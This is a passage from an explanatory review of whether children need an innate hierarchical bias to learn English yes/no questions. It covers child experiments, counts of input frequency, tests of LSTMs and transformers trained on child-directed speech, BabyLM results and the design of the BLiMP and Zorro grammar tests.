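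Crain and Nakayama therefore retested ten of the children who had made these errors, using sentences with two different auxiliaries, such as "The boy who is happy can see Mickey Mouse". The children's error rate rose from 65% to 79%, perhaps because some of them were less used to asking questions with *can*. But none of them copied the auxiliary from inside the describing clause. Their doubled questions began with the auxiliary of the main clause, so even the mistakes followed the hierarchical rule.

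Crain and Nakayama used the sentence "The big dog is scaring the cat that is shaking" to test whether children front the last auxiliary. That rule would produce "Is the big dog is scaring the cat that shaking?" Of 28 responses to this sentence, 26 were grammatical. A further experiment tested whether children begin with rules based on what noun phrases mean, and Crain and Nakayama concluded that the children's rule did not depend on meaning.

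Crain and Nakayama acknowledged that they could not exclude one alternative, again suggested by Pinker. Clauses like "who is watching Mickey Mouse" usually carry information that the listener already has. A child who avoided taking words out of such background clauses would form the questions correctly without using phrase structure. Sentences like "Every boy who is tall is taught to play basketball" could separate the two explanations, because the clause there does not refer to boys already under discussion. Crain and Nakayama guessed that children would get these right too, but they had no data. The method also gave the children some help, because the experimenter had just spoken the whole describing clause, with its auxiliary in place, and a child could repeat it as a block.

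### Children who do make the linear error

An innate hierarchical constraint implies that children should never front the wrong auxiliary, while a mere preference allows some errors. The difference matters because children occasionally made these linear errors in two new experiments reported in *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?* (Ambridge, Rowland and Pine, 2008). The first used *can* with 22 children aged three and a half to nearly eight, and the second used *is* with 33 children of about five.

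The choice of auxiliary helps explain why Crain and Nakayama might have missed these errors. The linear error with *is* produces the sequence "who smoking", as in "Is the boy who smoking is crazy?" Children almost never hear those two words together, so they could avoid the error by avoiding unusual word pairs, with no knowledge of phrase structure. Ambridge and colleagues note that simple neural networks had already avoided it using patterns of this kind. With *can*, the error produces "who run", as in "Can the boy who run fast can jump high?" Children do hear "who run", for example in "people who run", so avoiding unusual word pairs would not prevent this error.

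Doubled auxiliaries were again much more common than linear errors, at 24% of questions with *can* and 18% of questions with *is*. Ambridge and colleagues found a pattern of doubling that suggested children were sensitive to which words tend to occur together. They concluded that the data did not support an innate constraint, and that children may form a hierarchical grammar because the language they hear has one. Ambridge, Pine and Lieven (2014), in *Child language acquisition*, later argued that an innate universal grammar does not help to explain how children learn in this area or in four others.

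The occasional linear errors count against an innate constraint. A defender of the constraint could call them slips of the tongue, but then the doubled questions might be slips too and could no longer serve as evidence for the hierarchical rule. The errors are compatible with the weaker claim that children have a hierarchical bias. They were rare in both studies, and a child without this bias should make many more of them, unless the child has already learned the rule from the input.

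### How often children hear a deciding question

Whether the input teaches the rule depends partly on how many deciding questions it contains. Pullum and Scholz thought Chomsky's claims about their rarity were plainly false, since ordinary English seemed full of examples such as "Will those who are coming raise their hands?" The linguist Geoffrey Sampson had already noted "Did He who made the lamb make thee?", a line from a William Blake poem that many English children hear. When Pullum and Scholz searched the *Wall Street Journal*, the fifteenth question they found was a deciding one.

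They also counted questions that begin with words like *where*. In transcripts of speech to Nina, an American child then about two, they found "Where's the little blue crib that was in the house before?" The corresponding statement would be "The little blue crib that was in the house before is there", in which the first auxiliary is *was*. A speaker following the linear rule would move *was* and ask "Where was the little blue crib that in the house before is?"

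From such searches they estimated that at least 1% of questions are deciding ones. They then worked out how many a child would hear by the age of three, using a study by Hart and Risley that had recorded the speech around 42 young children. They took the figure for the children who heard least, those in families on welfare:

- 10 million words at 4 words per utterance make 2.5 million utterances.
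- About 30% of utterances are questions, which makes 750,000.
- If 1% of these are deciding, the child hears 7,500 by the age of three.

They added that the child would hear 750 even if the estimate were ten times too high, and they asked why that should not be enough.

Legate and Yang replied that newspapers are no guide to what toddlers hear, and that the Nina examples came from the one transcript, out of 56, that contained the most. They searched all 56, and did the same for another child, Adam:

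| Adult speech to the child | Nina | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 46,499 | 20,372 |
| Questions | 20,651 | 8,889 |
| Deciding yes/no questions | 0 | 0 |
| Deciding questions with *what*, *where* and so on | 14 | 4 |
| Deciding questions as a share of questions | 0.068% | 0.045% |
| Deciding questions as a share of sentences | 0.030% | 0.020% |

They also doubted some of the 18 they found. A child could take *what* to be the subject of "What's that you're drawing?", in which case nothing has moved and the question doesn't show whether the rule is hierarchical. They counted no examples of the standard kind, a yes/no question with an auxiliary inside its subject, in nearly 67,000 sentences.

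To judge whether 18 questions were enough, Legate and Yang looked at other grammatical rules that children learn at about the same age. English-speaking children stop leaving out subjects at around three. The evidence that English requires subjects comes from sentences with an empty *there*, such as "There is a dog", which made up 140 of 11,214 adult sentences, or about 1.2%. German and Dutch children learn where the verb goes at about the same age, from a type of sentence that also makes up about 1.2% of what they hear. French children learn another rule about verbs by eighteen months, and 7% of the sentences they hear support it. Legate and Yang reasoned that if the youngest children in Crain and Nakayama's experiment, aged three years and two months, had learned the hierarchical rule from examples, those examples should also make up about 1.2% of their input.

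The 1.2% yardstick is a share of all sentences, while the percentages that Legate and Yang give for Nina and Adam are shares of questions. (Perfors and colleagues repeat them as shares of sentences.) This difference in units doesn't weaken Legate and Yang's case. As a share of all sentences, Nina's figure is 0.030%, which is 40 times lower than the yardstick, the same gap that Legate and Yang report. Adam's is 60 times lower.

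The standard used to judge the counts is weaker than the counts themselves. It assumes that sentences of different types teach a child equally well, and that children learn only from direct evidence. It also assumes that children have mastered the hierarchical rule by three, although Ambridge and colleagues found that children of six and seven still got only about 65% of complex questions right. Scholz and Pullum answered their critics in the same journal issue with *Searching for arguments to support linguistic nativism*, and denied that they had to offer an alternative theory of how children learn. They had aimed to show that linguists had not yet done the work needed to support the argument.

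The two sides' estimates are fairly close. If 0.045% to 0.068% of the 750,000 questions in Pullum and Scholz's calculation are deciding ones, a child hears between 340 and 510 by the age of three, even in the families that talk least. That is not far below Pullum and Scholz's cautious estimate of 750. Nearly all of these would be questions with *what* or *where*, however, so the child would have to assume that yes/no questions work the same way. Brian MacWhinney, who co-founded CHILDES, later searched about three million utterances to children and found only one yes/no example. The two sides still disagree about whether a few hundred examples, plus any indirect evidence from the rest of the language, are enough for a learner without a hierarchical bias.

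### Training models on speech to children

Yedetore and colleagues tested this directly. They trained next-word models on their 9.6 million words from CHILDES, holding out a tenth for validation and testing. Unlike Perfors and colleagues, they kept the actual words. If sentences averaged five words and deciding questions were as frequent as in the speech to Nina and Adam, the training text would have contained about 340 to 520 of them, roughly as many as a child in a quiet family hears by age three.

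The researchers trained ten LSTMs and ten transformers, each from a different random start. The two designs process sentences very differently, so a result common to both is more likely to reflect the text than a quirk of one design. Before testing them on questions, the researchers checked that the models had learned the language of the corpus. On text held back from training, an n-gram model that used sequences of up to five words had a perplexity of 24.37. The LSTMs and transformers did better, averaging 20.05 and 19.69 respectively, so both had found regularities that short word sequences do not capture.

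The models also did well on Zorro, the test used for BabyBERTa. On each phenomenon, most models scored above 90%, though at least one scored near chance. Some got every pair right on some phenomena. By the standards of previous research, the models learned successfully from child-sized input, but Zorro does not test which auxiliary goes to the front of a yes/no question.

For that, Yedetore and colleagues generated statements from common words in CHILDES, each with one auxiliary inside a clause describing the subject and another in the main clause. They turned every statement into six questions by placing either auxiliary at the front and then deleting the first auxiliary, the main one or neither. "The dog who has seen a boy did try" gives these:

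| Question | Auxiliary at the front | Auxiliary deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Has the dog who seen a boy did try? | First | First |
| Has the dog who has seen a boy try? | First | Main |
| Has the dog who has seen a boy did try? | First | None |
| Did the dog who seen a boy did try? | Main | First |
| Did the dog who has seen a boy try? | Main | Main |
| Did the dog who has seen a boy did try? | Main | None |

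The linear rule produces the question in the top row, and the hierarchical rule produces "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" The question in the last row is the doubling error that children make. It is ungrammatical, but a speaker needs only phrase structure to produce it.

The statements need two auxiliaries that take different verb forms, here *has* with *seen* and *did* with *try*. Otherwise the same question can come from two different statements. "Did the boy who did see the person laugh?" is correct if it comes from "The boy who did see the person did laugh", but it could also come from "The boy who did see the person can laugh" if the speaker copied the first auxiliary to the front and dropped the main one. When the verb forms differ, the first word of the question can be matched to one auxiliary.

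For each group of six, the researchers recorded which question had the lowest perplexity. The correct question was the second-rarest choice for both LSTMs and transformers. Together, the correct question and the doubling error made up 26% of the LSTMs' choices and 27% of the transformers', less than the third expected by chance. In more than 70% of cases, the models favoured a question that can be formed only by relying at least partly on word order. A scoring method that also corrected for word frequency gave similar results.

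The models most often chose "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?" rather than the question the linear rule produces. Its relative clause is intact, and almost every short stretch of it looks like normal English. It is ungrammatical because *has* at the start requires *tried* at the end, eight words later. A model that had mostly learned which words belong close together would be likely to choose this question. Children instead tend to leave an extra auxiliary in the main clause, an error the models seldom chose.

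Yedetore and colleagues give two possible reasons why the models did so much worse here than on Zorro. Yes/no questions may be harder to learn than the other phenomena, as writers have long supposed. Or the test may be stricter, because a model has to prefer the right question to five others instead of one.

### Turning statements into questions

The hierarchical rule relates a statement to a question, but the six-way test includes only questions. Yedetore and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the models had to turn statements into questions. They took every yes/no question from a part of CHILDES annotated with phrase structure and worked out the matching statement. The models then trained on 10,870 pairs such as "you can spell your name . can you spell your name ?"

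Using this training alone would mean assuming that children learn about yes/no questions only from yes/no questions. Half of the models therefore first learned to predict words across the whole corpus, as in the first experiment, so that they also had indirect evidence. The other half trained only on the pairs.

On ordinary pairs held out from training, all the models chose the right first word almost every time, which shows that they had learned to form the kind of question parents ask. The transformers got the whole question right 87% of the time after training on pairs alone and 93% when they had also learned from the whole corpus. The LSTMs scored 68% and 66%, probably because they have to compress the whole statement into a fixed-length summary before copying it out.

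The researchers then gave the models statements like "a boy who is playing can try", where the linear rule puts *is* first and the hierarchical rule puts *can* first. They scored only the first word, so that a model would not be marked wrong for later producing "baby" instead of "child". Both the LSTMs and the transformers followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one, whether or not they had trained on the whole corpus. Training on the whole corpus modestly increased hierarchical behaviour in the LSTMs and reduced it in the transformers.

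The models had not really learned the linear rule either. Their choice of first word depended on which two auxiliaries the statement contained. With some pairs, they usually began the question with a third auxiliary that was not in the statement. With others, they usually chose whichever came first. With a third group, they usually chose the same auxiliary regardless of order. Earlier writers on yes/no questions had rarely considered rules tied to particular words. A theory of what children bring to learning has to explain why they adopt neither rules like these nor the linear one.

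Neither experiment is an ideal simulation of how children learn. Children may learn by predicting words, but they do not practise converting statements into questions, and Piantadosi doubts that they face such a task. The first experiment trains the models more naturally, while the second tests the rule better. Because the models failed in both, the weakness of either design does not easily explain the result.

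### Four positions on what a learner needs

Yedetore and colleagues use these results to sort the possible positions by how much they assume to be innate, starting with the least:

| Which learners will generalise as people do from speech to children? | What the evidence implies |
|---|---|
| Any learner | False |
| Any learner that captures the statistical patterns of its training text | False |
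| Some general-purpose learners, but not others | Open |
| Only learners with a hierarchical bias | Open, and favoured by Yedetore and colleagues |

The claim that any learner is sufficient was never plausible, because a model that looks only at pairs of neighbouring words cannot connect a subject to a distant verb, however much text it sees. The experiments show that good prediction is not sufficient either. The LSTMs and transformers predicted speech to children well and handled ordinary questions almost perfectly, but they did not treat the questions that test for a hierarchical rule the way people do.

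Testing only LSTMs and transformers cannot settle which of the remaining positions is right, because some other general learner might succeed where these two failed. Yedetore and colleagues still lean towards the view that learners need a hierarchical bias, because LSTMs and transformers were the best general-purpose learners available for modelling the statistics of language. If speech to children contained evidence clear enough for some general learner to use, these two would probably have been able to use it.

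They also consider the most promising alternative to an innate preference, that a learner could discover phrase structure from other sentences and then apply it to questions. Training on large amounts of web text does seem to give models a preference for hierarchical rules. But in the second experiment, training first on the whole CHILDES corpus brought no consistent gain, so these models did not use the indirect evidence in that text.

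The strength of this inference depends on whether the models' training data was comparable to what children receive. The models were trained on 8.5 million words, slightly fewer than the 10 to 33 million that American children hear by age three, and transcripts lack the intonation, physical setting and interaction that might show a child where phrases begin and end. Yedetore and colleagues accept that information beyond the words may explain the difference between children and the models, and conclude only that learning from text alone requires stronger biases than these networks have.

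They also point out that their test is better at detecting failure than at proving success, because a model could pass by using a shortcut the test does not detect. This is compatible with Warstadt and Bowman's view that a model's success is better evidence about children than its failure. A low score on the six-way test is good evidence that a model has not learned the rule, but weaker evidence that a child could not learn it from the same speech.

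Even if children need a hierarchical bias, that would not prove Chomsky's claim that they have an innate constraint specific to language. The bias could be only a preference, or it could come from more general abilities. Defenders of the constraint still have to show that nothing weaker would be enough, and this is harder to show because some children sometimes front the wrong auxiliary.

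## Views in between, and what a trained model can prove

An innate constraint on syntax could explain why children learn the hierarchical rule when small models do not, but other explanations assume less. Children may have a strong bias that is not specific to syntax, or they may learn from information that transcripts leave out. Other researchers think that current models cannot settle the question, because the results depend too much on assumptions about the learner, the input and the test.

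### A strong bias, but a general one

A preference for short descriptions is one candidate for a general bias. It led a learner built by Perfors and colleagues to adopt phrase structure, and it would help a learner find structure in many things besides language.

Warstadt and Bowman think a model with such biases can still serve as an existence proof, as long as its biases are no stronger than a child's. They also doubt that general and language-specific biases can be precisely separated. Chomsky's later work reduces the main innate endowment for language to unbounded Merge, the ability to combine smaller units into larger ones without limit. On this account, Merge arose before language, mainly as an aid to abstract thought. A hierarchical bias with that origin would be innate, but it would be odd to call it specific to language.

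Limited memory is another candidate. According to Newport's "less is more" hypothesis, children learn language well partly because they can take in only a little at a time. Müller (2025), in *Large Language Models*, uses this to explain why children are more likely than adults to regularise, that is, to turn inconsistent input into a consistent rule. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger is not always better*, cite some support from Elman (1993), whose small recurrent network learned English embedded clauses only if it started with simple sentences or a restricted memory. Rohde and Plaut (1999) found no such benefit with more realistic text, and found that holding back complex sentences could even hinder learning. But simplifying the early text does not limit the learner's memory, so these results do not directly test Newport's idea.

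Unlike children, transformers keep every word in their context available without decay. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, note that people sometimes accept "The keys on the table is rusty", apparently because *table* interferes with their memory of the subject. Transformers make this mistake much less often. In several studies, reducing a model's access to earlier words made its predictions fit human reading times better. Oh and Linzen therefore call for models with human-like memory, trained on human amounts of text. Their evidence is about how people read, so it does not show that forgetting helps children learn grammar. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, argues that even for reading, a model's fit to the data shows nothing unless researchers have independent grounds for choosing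 that model.

### Input that is richer than text

Others attribute the difference to the input. Children hear intonation and pauses, see what people are talking about, and use language to get things done. In "The boy who has talked can read", a pause after *talked* could show a child where the subject ends. A child who can see which boy the speaker means also has a reason to treat "the boy who has talked" as one unit. Bazin and colleagues add that parents gesture as they speak and refer to objects the child can see, so a word from a parent may teach more than a word from television.

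Warstadt and Bowman conclude that researchers should explore richer input before deciding that learners need more innate knowledge of language than current models have. This is hard because the closest record of a child's own view, from cameras worn on the heads of children under three, contains only one to two million words, equivalent to a few months of input. Early models that learned from images as well as text also gained little in grammar. A lack of richer input is a plausible explanation for the models' failures, but so far no one has used such input to build a model that succeeds.

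Müller, who rejects Chomsky's theories on other grounds, thinks that current language models do not refute them, because modelling a child would require a realistic amount of input connected to the world and a simulation of the growing brain. Müller still thinks the models' success makes innate grammar less plausible. Bowers, in *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks*, also stresses how poorly networks' training and resources match children's, but defends innate linguistic knowledge. The mismatch can support either side, because a model might fail for lack of advantages that children have, or succeed because of advantages that children lack.

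### What follows from a success and from a failure

Suppose that a model trains on a child-sized corpus and then passes a test of the hierarchical rule. Getting from this result to a conclusion about children takes several steps:

1. This model, trained on this corpus, passed this test.
2. If the test is valid, the model learned the rule.
3. The corpus therefore contained enough information for this model to learn it.
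4. If the corpus was realistic, a child's input also contains enough for this model.
5. If the model was a neutral learner, a child could learn the rule from that input without an innate bias for it.

A failure supports a similar chain, ending in the conclusion that a child could not learn the rule without an innate bias. The assumptions have the same names, but they require different things:

| Assumption | To draw a conclusion from success | To draw a conclusion from failure |
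|---|---|---|
| Neutral learner | The model has no bias specific to language, and its general biases are no stronger than a child's | The model's general learning abilities are at least as good as a child's |
| Realistic input | The corpus is no more helpful than a child's input | The corpus is at least as helpful as a child's input, including sights, sounds and interaction |
| Valid test | Only a model that has learned the rule will pass | Any model that has learned the rule will pass |

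Without these assumptions, a success shows only that the corpus was enough for that model, and a failure shows only that the model did not learn from it. Warstadt and Bowman prefer to rely on successes because a model's other handicaps make a success more convincing but could also explain a failure.

Neutrality is the hardest of these assumptions to check. In *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*, Baroni (2021) quotes several papers that treat neural networks as unbiased or linguistically uninformed, and argues that networks "are linguistic theories, not blank slates". Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained networks on a few examples that fitted both a hierarchical and a linear rule. Transformers and LSTMs with attention inferred the hierarchical rule, while LSTMs without attention inferred the linear one. In the experiments that Warstadt and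 Bowman rely on, however, neither design favoured hierarchical rules, so a network's bias may depend on the task. A mildly biased transformer's success would still be evidence against an innate constraint specific to language, because nobody designed attention to encode grammar.

Researchers can also use models to test the opposing view. Linzen (2018), in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*, suggests asking whether an innate constraint that linguists propose helps a learner acquire the structure in question.

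### Kodner, Payne and Heinz's reply to Piantadosi

Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, disagree with Warstadt and Bowman and argue that models' failures are more informative than their successes, partly because models can pass grammar tests for the wrong reasons. In two-thirds of BLiMP's subject–verb agreement sentences, the subject stands right next to the verb. In the rest, such as "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", another noun comes between them, but the verb still agrees with the first noun. A model that always made the verb agree with the leftmost noun would get every pair right without using phrase structure. Neural networks often find such shortcuts. On a multiple-choice test of questions about images, models that saw only the four possible answers chose correctly 52.9% of the time.

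Whether success or failure says more about the input depends on the learner and the test. These invented probabilities show how:

| | Chance of passing if the input is enough | Chance of passing if it is not | A pass favours "enough" by a factor of | A failure favours "not enough" by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak learner, strict test | 30% | 5% | 6 | 1.4 |
| Weak learner, test with shortcuts | 55% | 40% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
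| Strong learner, test with shortcuts | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 12 |

The factor for a pass is the chance of passing when the input is enough divided by the chance of passing when it is not. For a failure, it is the chance of failing when the input is not enough divided by the chance of failing when it is. If the test is strict, Warstadt and Bowman are right that success is more informative than failure for a weak learner, meaning one that lacks many of a child's advantages. Such a learner is likely to fail whether or not the input is enough, so its success is surprising. Shortcuts remove most of the value of that success, but they do not make the weak learner's failure much more informative. For a failure to be very informative, the learner must be almost certain to succeed when the input is enough.

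Kodner and colleagues also ask a different question, which is whether the model learns as children do. Similar behaviour does not show that it does, because different mechanisms can produce the same result, as when a digital and an analogue clock show the same time. But a difference in behaviour does show that this particular model is not a good account of children. In several languages, between 5% and 10% of young children's past-tense forms wrongly follow the regular pattern, like "feeled" for "felt". The opposite error, like "wang" for "winged", makes up less than 1%. Kodner and colleagues report that neural networks still do not reproduce this imbalance, even when their overall accuracy is high.

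The point about clocks counts against Piantadosi's claim that language models are theories of human language. It is a weaker objection to the existence proof, which concerns only what can be learned from the input. An aeroplane similarly shows that flight is possible without feathers, even though it doesn't explain how birds fly.

Kodner and colleagues also object to Piantadosi's appeal to Chater and Vitányi's proof that a learner can find the right grammar among all possible computations. They point out that the proof covers only sentences generated by a computable process, and that its learner makes calculations no computer could carry out. Results in computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what learners can acquire from given data and resources, show that learning with limited time and data requires a restricted set of hypotheses. If small models ever succeed, Kodner and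 colleagues expect built-in structure to be the reason, and they ask how Piantadosi's proposed biases and cognitive limitations would differ from an innate grammar.

One answer is that a memory limit affects everything a child learns, whereas Chomsky's constraint applies specifically to grammatical rules. The mathematical results show that some restriction is necessary, but not that it has to be about syntax.

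### Language models as proxies for another theory

Some researchers use language models without claiming that they are theories of human language. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026) calls this the Proxy View. On this view, a model's performance indicates how well another theory, with weaker linguistic biases than Chomsky's, would do. Unlike a language model, that theory would distinguish what is grammatical from what is merely likely. It would also separate what speakers know from what their memory allows, and so explain why "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" is grammatical but very hard to understand.

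Language models are useful because it may be difficult to run such a theory on a real corpus. They also lack strong linguistic biases, so whether one learns a pattern from child-sized input might indicate whether the theory could. Ziv and colleagues count even the slightest preference for the grammatical continuation as a pass, because they require the model only to approximate the rule.

They tested eight models on questions with two gaps and on sentences like "Who did you say that loves Sue?", which is ungrammatical with *that* and fine without it. The smallest models had trained on 8.6 million tokens of CHILDES, or about ten months of input at 30,000 words a day. The largest, LLaMA 3.2, had trained on about nine trillion, or more than 800,000 years of input. Every model except LLaMA preferred the ungrammatical version in the great majority of pairs. They included BERT and GPT-2, which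 had centuries of input, in case such models need more text than children do. They included LLaMA to see whether such designs could approximate the patterns at all. LLaMA's better results suggest that they can with enough text, and that the smaller models did not fail simply because they could not represent the patterns.

Ziv and colleagues also used models to ask why human languages resemble each other. If a neutral learner acquires real languages more easily than artificial ones, ease of learning could help explain why no community speaks the artificial ones. Following an experiment by Kallini and colleagues, they trained transformers on Wikipedia text in up to four languages (English, Italian, Russian and Hebrew) and on altered versions of the same text. They measured difficulty by the models' perplexity during training.

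| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| Reversing each sentence from a random point onwards | The altered versions of English, Italian and Russian were harder than the originals |
| Reversing the whole sentence | Reversed Italian was easier than real Italian |
| Swapping the first and third tokens | The altered version was easier in all four languages |
| Placing a marker three tokens after each verb instead of right after it | Altered Italian and Russian were easier than English with the marker right after the verb |

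Only the partial reversals support the idea that a neutral learner would favour real languages. Comparisons between languages are weak evidence, because perplexity also reflects differences in vocabulary and word forms, but the swapped tokens are a problem for the idea within every language. Ziv and colleagues warn that these inferences are weak either way, since communication and history also shape languages. They mainly want supporters of the Proxy View to say what their theory is. Until someone does, nobody can tell how closely a language model resembles that theory, which limits what their negative results can show, as well as any positive ones.

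### What the BabyLM results leave open

The BabyLM Challenge has produced many of the models that could serve as existence proofs or proxies. Wilcox and colleagues, who organised it, say that a model can count against the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument only if it has seen no more examples of a structure than a child typically hears. They do not think that spaces between words give models a decisive advantage. They worry more about web text, which may contain linguistics textbooks that explain the sentences researchers use as tests.

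In the first challenge in 2023, the best models scored a few percentage points below people on BLiMP. Wilcox and colleagues conclude that models can learn robust grammatical generalisations from human-scale text, but not yet in a psychologically plausible way. Most of the winning model's changes to the transformer had no clear psychological meaning, and the model trained on the same text for hundreds of epochs. The text that the small models generate is often repetitive and sometimes nonsensical. Wilcox and colleagues see these models as a population of efficient learners that researchers can study to form hypotheses about how children learn.

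Bazin and colleagues draw a more negative conclusion from the later results. The best model in their review scored 81% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, against a human baseline of nearly 90%. On a test of the structures used in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments, a next-word prediction model trained on 10 million words scored 65%. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results do not show that general biases are enough, so they do not refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. They add that the results do not prove the need for an innate grammar either, because the failures of current models do not show that learning without one is impossible.

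This is a fair verdict on the argument as a whole, but if a model has reliably learned a single structure, that still shows the structure can be learned, even if the model's overall score is low.

Bazin and colleagues also question the assumptions behind the experiments. Researchers have not agreed on what a realistic corpus contains. Only about 10% of the training text for the 2024 winner was child-directed speech, and the 2025 winner in the 10-million-word category had none. Children hear more complex sentences as they grow, but most models are not trained on text ordered this way. Models are also trained on the same text several times, while a child hears each sentence once.

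These differences matter most to researchers who want to build a system that learns by the same computations as a child. Bazin and colleagues reason that such a system should respond when its input becomes more like a child's. In the studies they review, increasing the share of transcribed or child-directed speech made no consistent difference. Either adult text is just as informative and children's biases differ from the models', or children respond to something that models don't, such as whether the speaker is their caretaker.

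A model that responds weakly to child-directed speech may still learn as children do, though. Bazin and colleagues themselves cite research showing that Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little of it, yet these children still learn their language. The researchers reply that the language young children hear is all speech, so at least the share of transcribed speech in the training data should affect a model that learns as children do.

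## Whether grammaticality tests measure grammatical competence

Both sides of the debate rely on grammar test scores, most of which come from BLiMP and Zorro. Whether these scores reflect knowledge of grammar depends on how researchers build the tests' sentence pairs.

### How BLiMP and Zorro are built

In *BLiMP*, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) chose contrasts that syntax textbooks often discuss and wrote a template for each of 67 pair types. A script filled every template with words from a list of more than 3,000, producing 1,000 pairs of each type. The list records each word's grammatical properties, so the script can give an object only to verbs that take one. The two sentences in a pair have the same length and differ in one word or in word order, as in "Which bikes is John fixing?" and "Which is John fixing bikes?"

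Templates can supply any number of ungrammatical sentences, but they also produce implausible ones, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that this does no harm because both sentences in a pair are equally implausible. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) are less sure. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, they cite experiments in which implausible content may have affected people's judgements even when they only had to choose between two sentences.

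Huebner and colleagues created Zorro because many of BLiMP's words are rare in speech to children. One BLiMP pair contrasts "These casseroles disgust Kayla" with "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". The word *casseroles* may not appear in a child-sized training corpus, so a model could fail this pair because of the unfamiliar noun rather than the agreement. Zorro therefore uses only words that are single tokens in BabyBERTa's vocabulary.

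Zorro's small vocabulary left too few suitable words for one of BLiMP's 12 categories, which includes sentences like "There was bound to be a fish escaping", so Huebner and colleagues dropped it. They kept between one and four pair types from each of the other categories, while BLiMP has up to nine. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues found that Zorro's templates were also simpler and less varied than BLiMP's, so knowing the words is not the only reason a model scores higher on Zorro.

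### What people score

To check that speakers agreed with the templates, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people in the United States choose the better sentence in five pairs of each type. Individual choices matched the intended answer 88.6% of the time on average, and the majority choice for each pair matched it 96.4% of the time.

The BabyLM Challenge uses the lower figure, a typical person's score, as its human baseline. The majority figure is probably closer to what speakers know about English, because a vote removes most slips of attention, and Bazin and colleagues suggest that it may be the more accurate baseline. The best model in their review scored 86%, about 3 points below a typical person and 10 points below the majority. Both human figures come from only 335 of the 67,000 pairs. The majority figure was also bound to be high, because Warstadt and colleagues rejected any pair type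 on which the majority missed the intended answer more than once in five pairs.

### Likely sentences and grammatical sentences

Minimal-pair tests compare the probabilities of sentences, but probability is not the same as grammaticality. Nobody had any reason to say Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", yet English speakers recognise it as grammatical. Conversely, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, found that GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". People usually talk about one moon, which raises the probability of "The moon emerge" more than the agreement error lowers it.

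Hu and colleagues set out when comparing probabilities is informative all the same. In their account, a speaker has a message *m* and puts it into words, usually grammatically but with a small probability ε of making an error. With some simplifying assumptions, the two sentences of a well-matched pair have these probabilities:

log P(grammatical sentence) ≈ log P(m)

log P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

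A is roughly constant from pair to pair and depends mainly on how many different errors were possible. Both lines contain log P(m), so subtracting one from the other cancels it and leaves the penalty for the error. This works only if the ungrammatical sentence is a likely mistake in expressing the same message.

Suppose the message of "The moon emerges" has a surprisal of 12 bits and a grammatical error adds 6. "The moon emerge" then has a surprisal of 18 bits, which makes it less probable than "The moon emerges". But if the message of "The moons emerge" has a surprisal of 20 bits, the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" is more probable than "The moons emerge". Those two sentences differ by a single letter, so a pair can look minimal and still compare two different messages.

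Hu and colleagues tested this account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. If message probability matters as much as they think, then when the grammatical sentence in a pair is likely, the ungrammatical one should be fairly likely too. The two probabilities were strongly correlated, but less so when the sentences were less alike in meaning. Differences in probability within a pair also correlated with differences in how acceptable people found the two sentences. Under the account, this second correlation should weaken as the meanings diverge, but in Chinese it did not clearly do so.

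The account also implies that probability should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences are not compared in pairs. Hu and colleagues pooled all the English sentences and measured how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. No combination of model and scoring formula exceeded 75% (guessing gives 50%), although the same models passed about 80% of the original pairs.

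### Whether models and people take the same test

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models to judge single sentences, as linguists usually ask people to. The models tended to call a sentence correct whether it was or not, and they often changed their answers when asked again, while the 80 people in the study were largely consistent. Hu and other researchers replied that the same models did almost perfectly when tested on the probabilities they assigned to paired sentences. They argue that answering a question about grammar takes more than knowing the grammar. A model whose training text never included the word "grammatical" might know English just as well but be unable to answer.

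In *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) call this a double standard, because people judge one sentence at a time while models only have to choose between two. They argue that if probability reflected grammaticality, a cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found for each of 13 models classified only 55% to 61% of sentences correctly, both on the sentences from the earlier study and on BLiMP.

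Hu and colleagues expected that no probability cut-off would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Grammatical sentences can be arbitrarily long, so there are infinitely many, and the probabilities of all sentences add up to 1. Only finitely many grammatical sentences can therefore be more probable than any given ungrammatical sentence, and the rest must fall below it. The failed cut-offs show that a sentence's total probability cannot serve as a judgement of its grammaticality, but they are weak evidence of whether the model has learned the contrast in a particular pair. Inferring from them that the model lacks competence would be a case of a more general mistake that Millière and Rathkopf (2026) describe in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, which is to overlook side demands of a task that make a competent model fail.

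Leivada and colleagues are right that a person can do something here that a model's probabilities alone cannot. But their objection applies less to BLiMP than to other comparisons, because BLiMP's human baseline also comes from choices between paired sentences. Small models trained on speech to children can't answer questions about grammar, so the probabilities they assign to paired sentences are the main evidence available about their grammatical competence.

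Comparing sentences that convey the same message isolates how much a grammatical error lowers a sentence's probability, but it doesn't show why. The model might have learned a rule over phrase structure, or it might have rarely seen two particular words side by side.

### A model that looked only at neighbouring words

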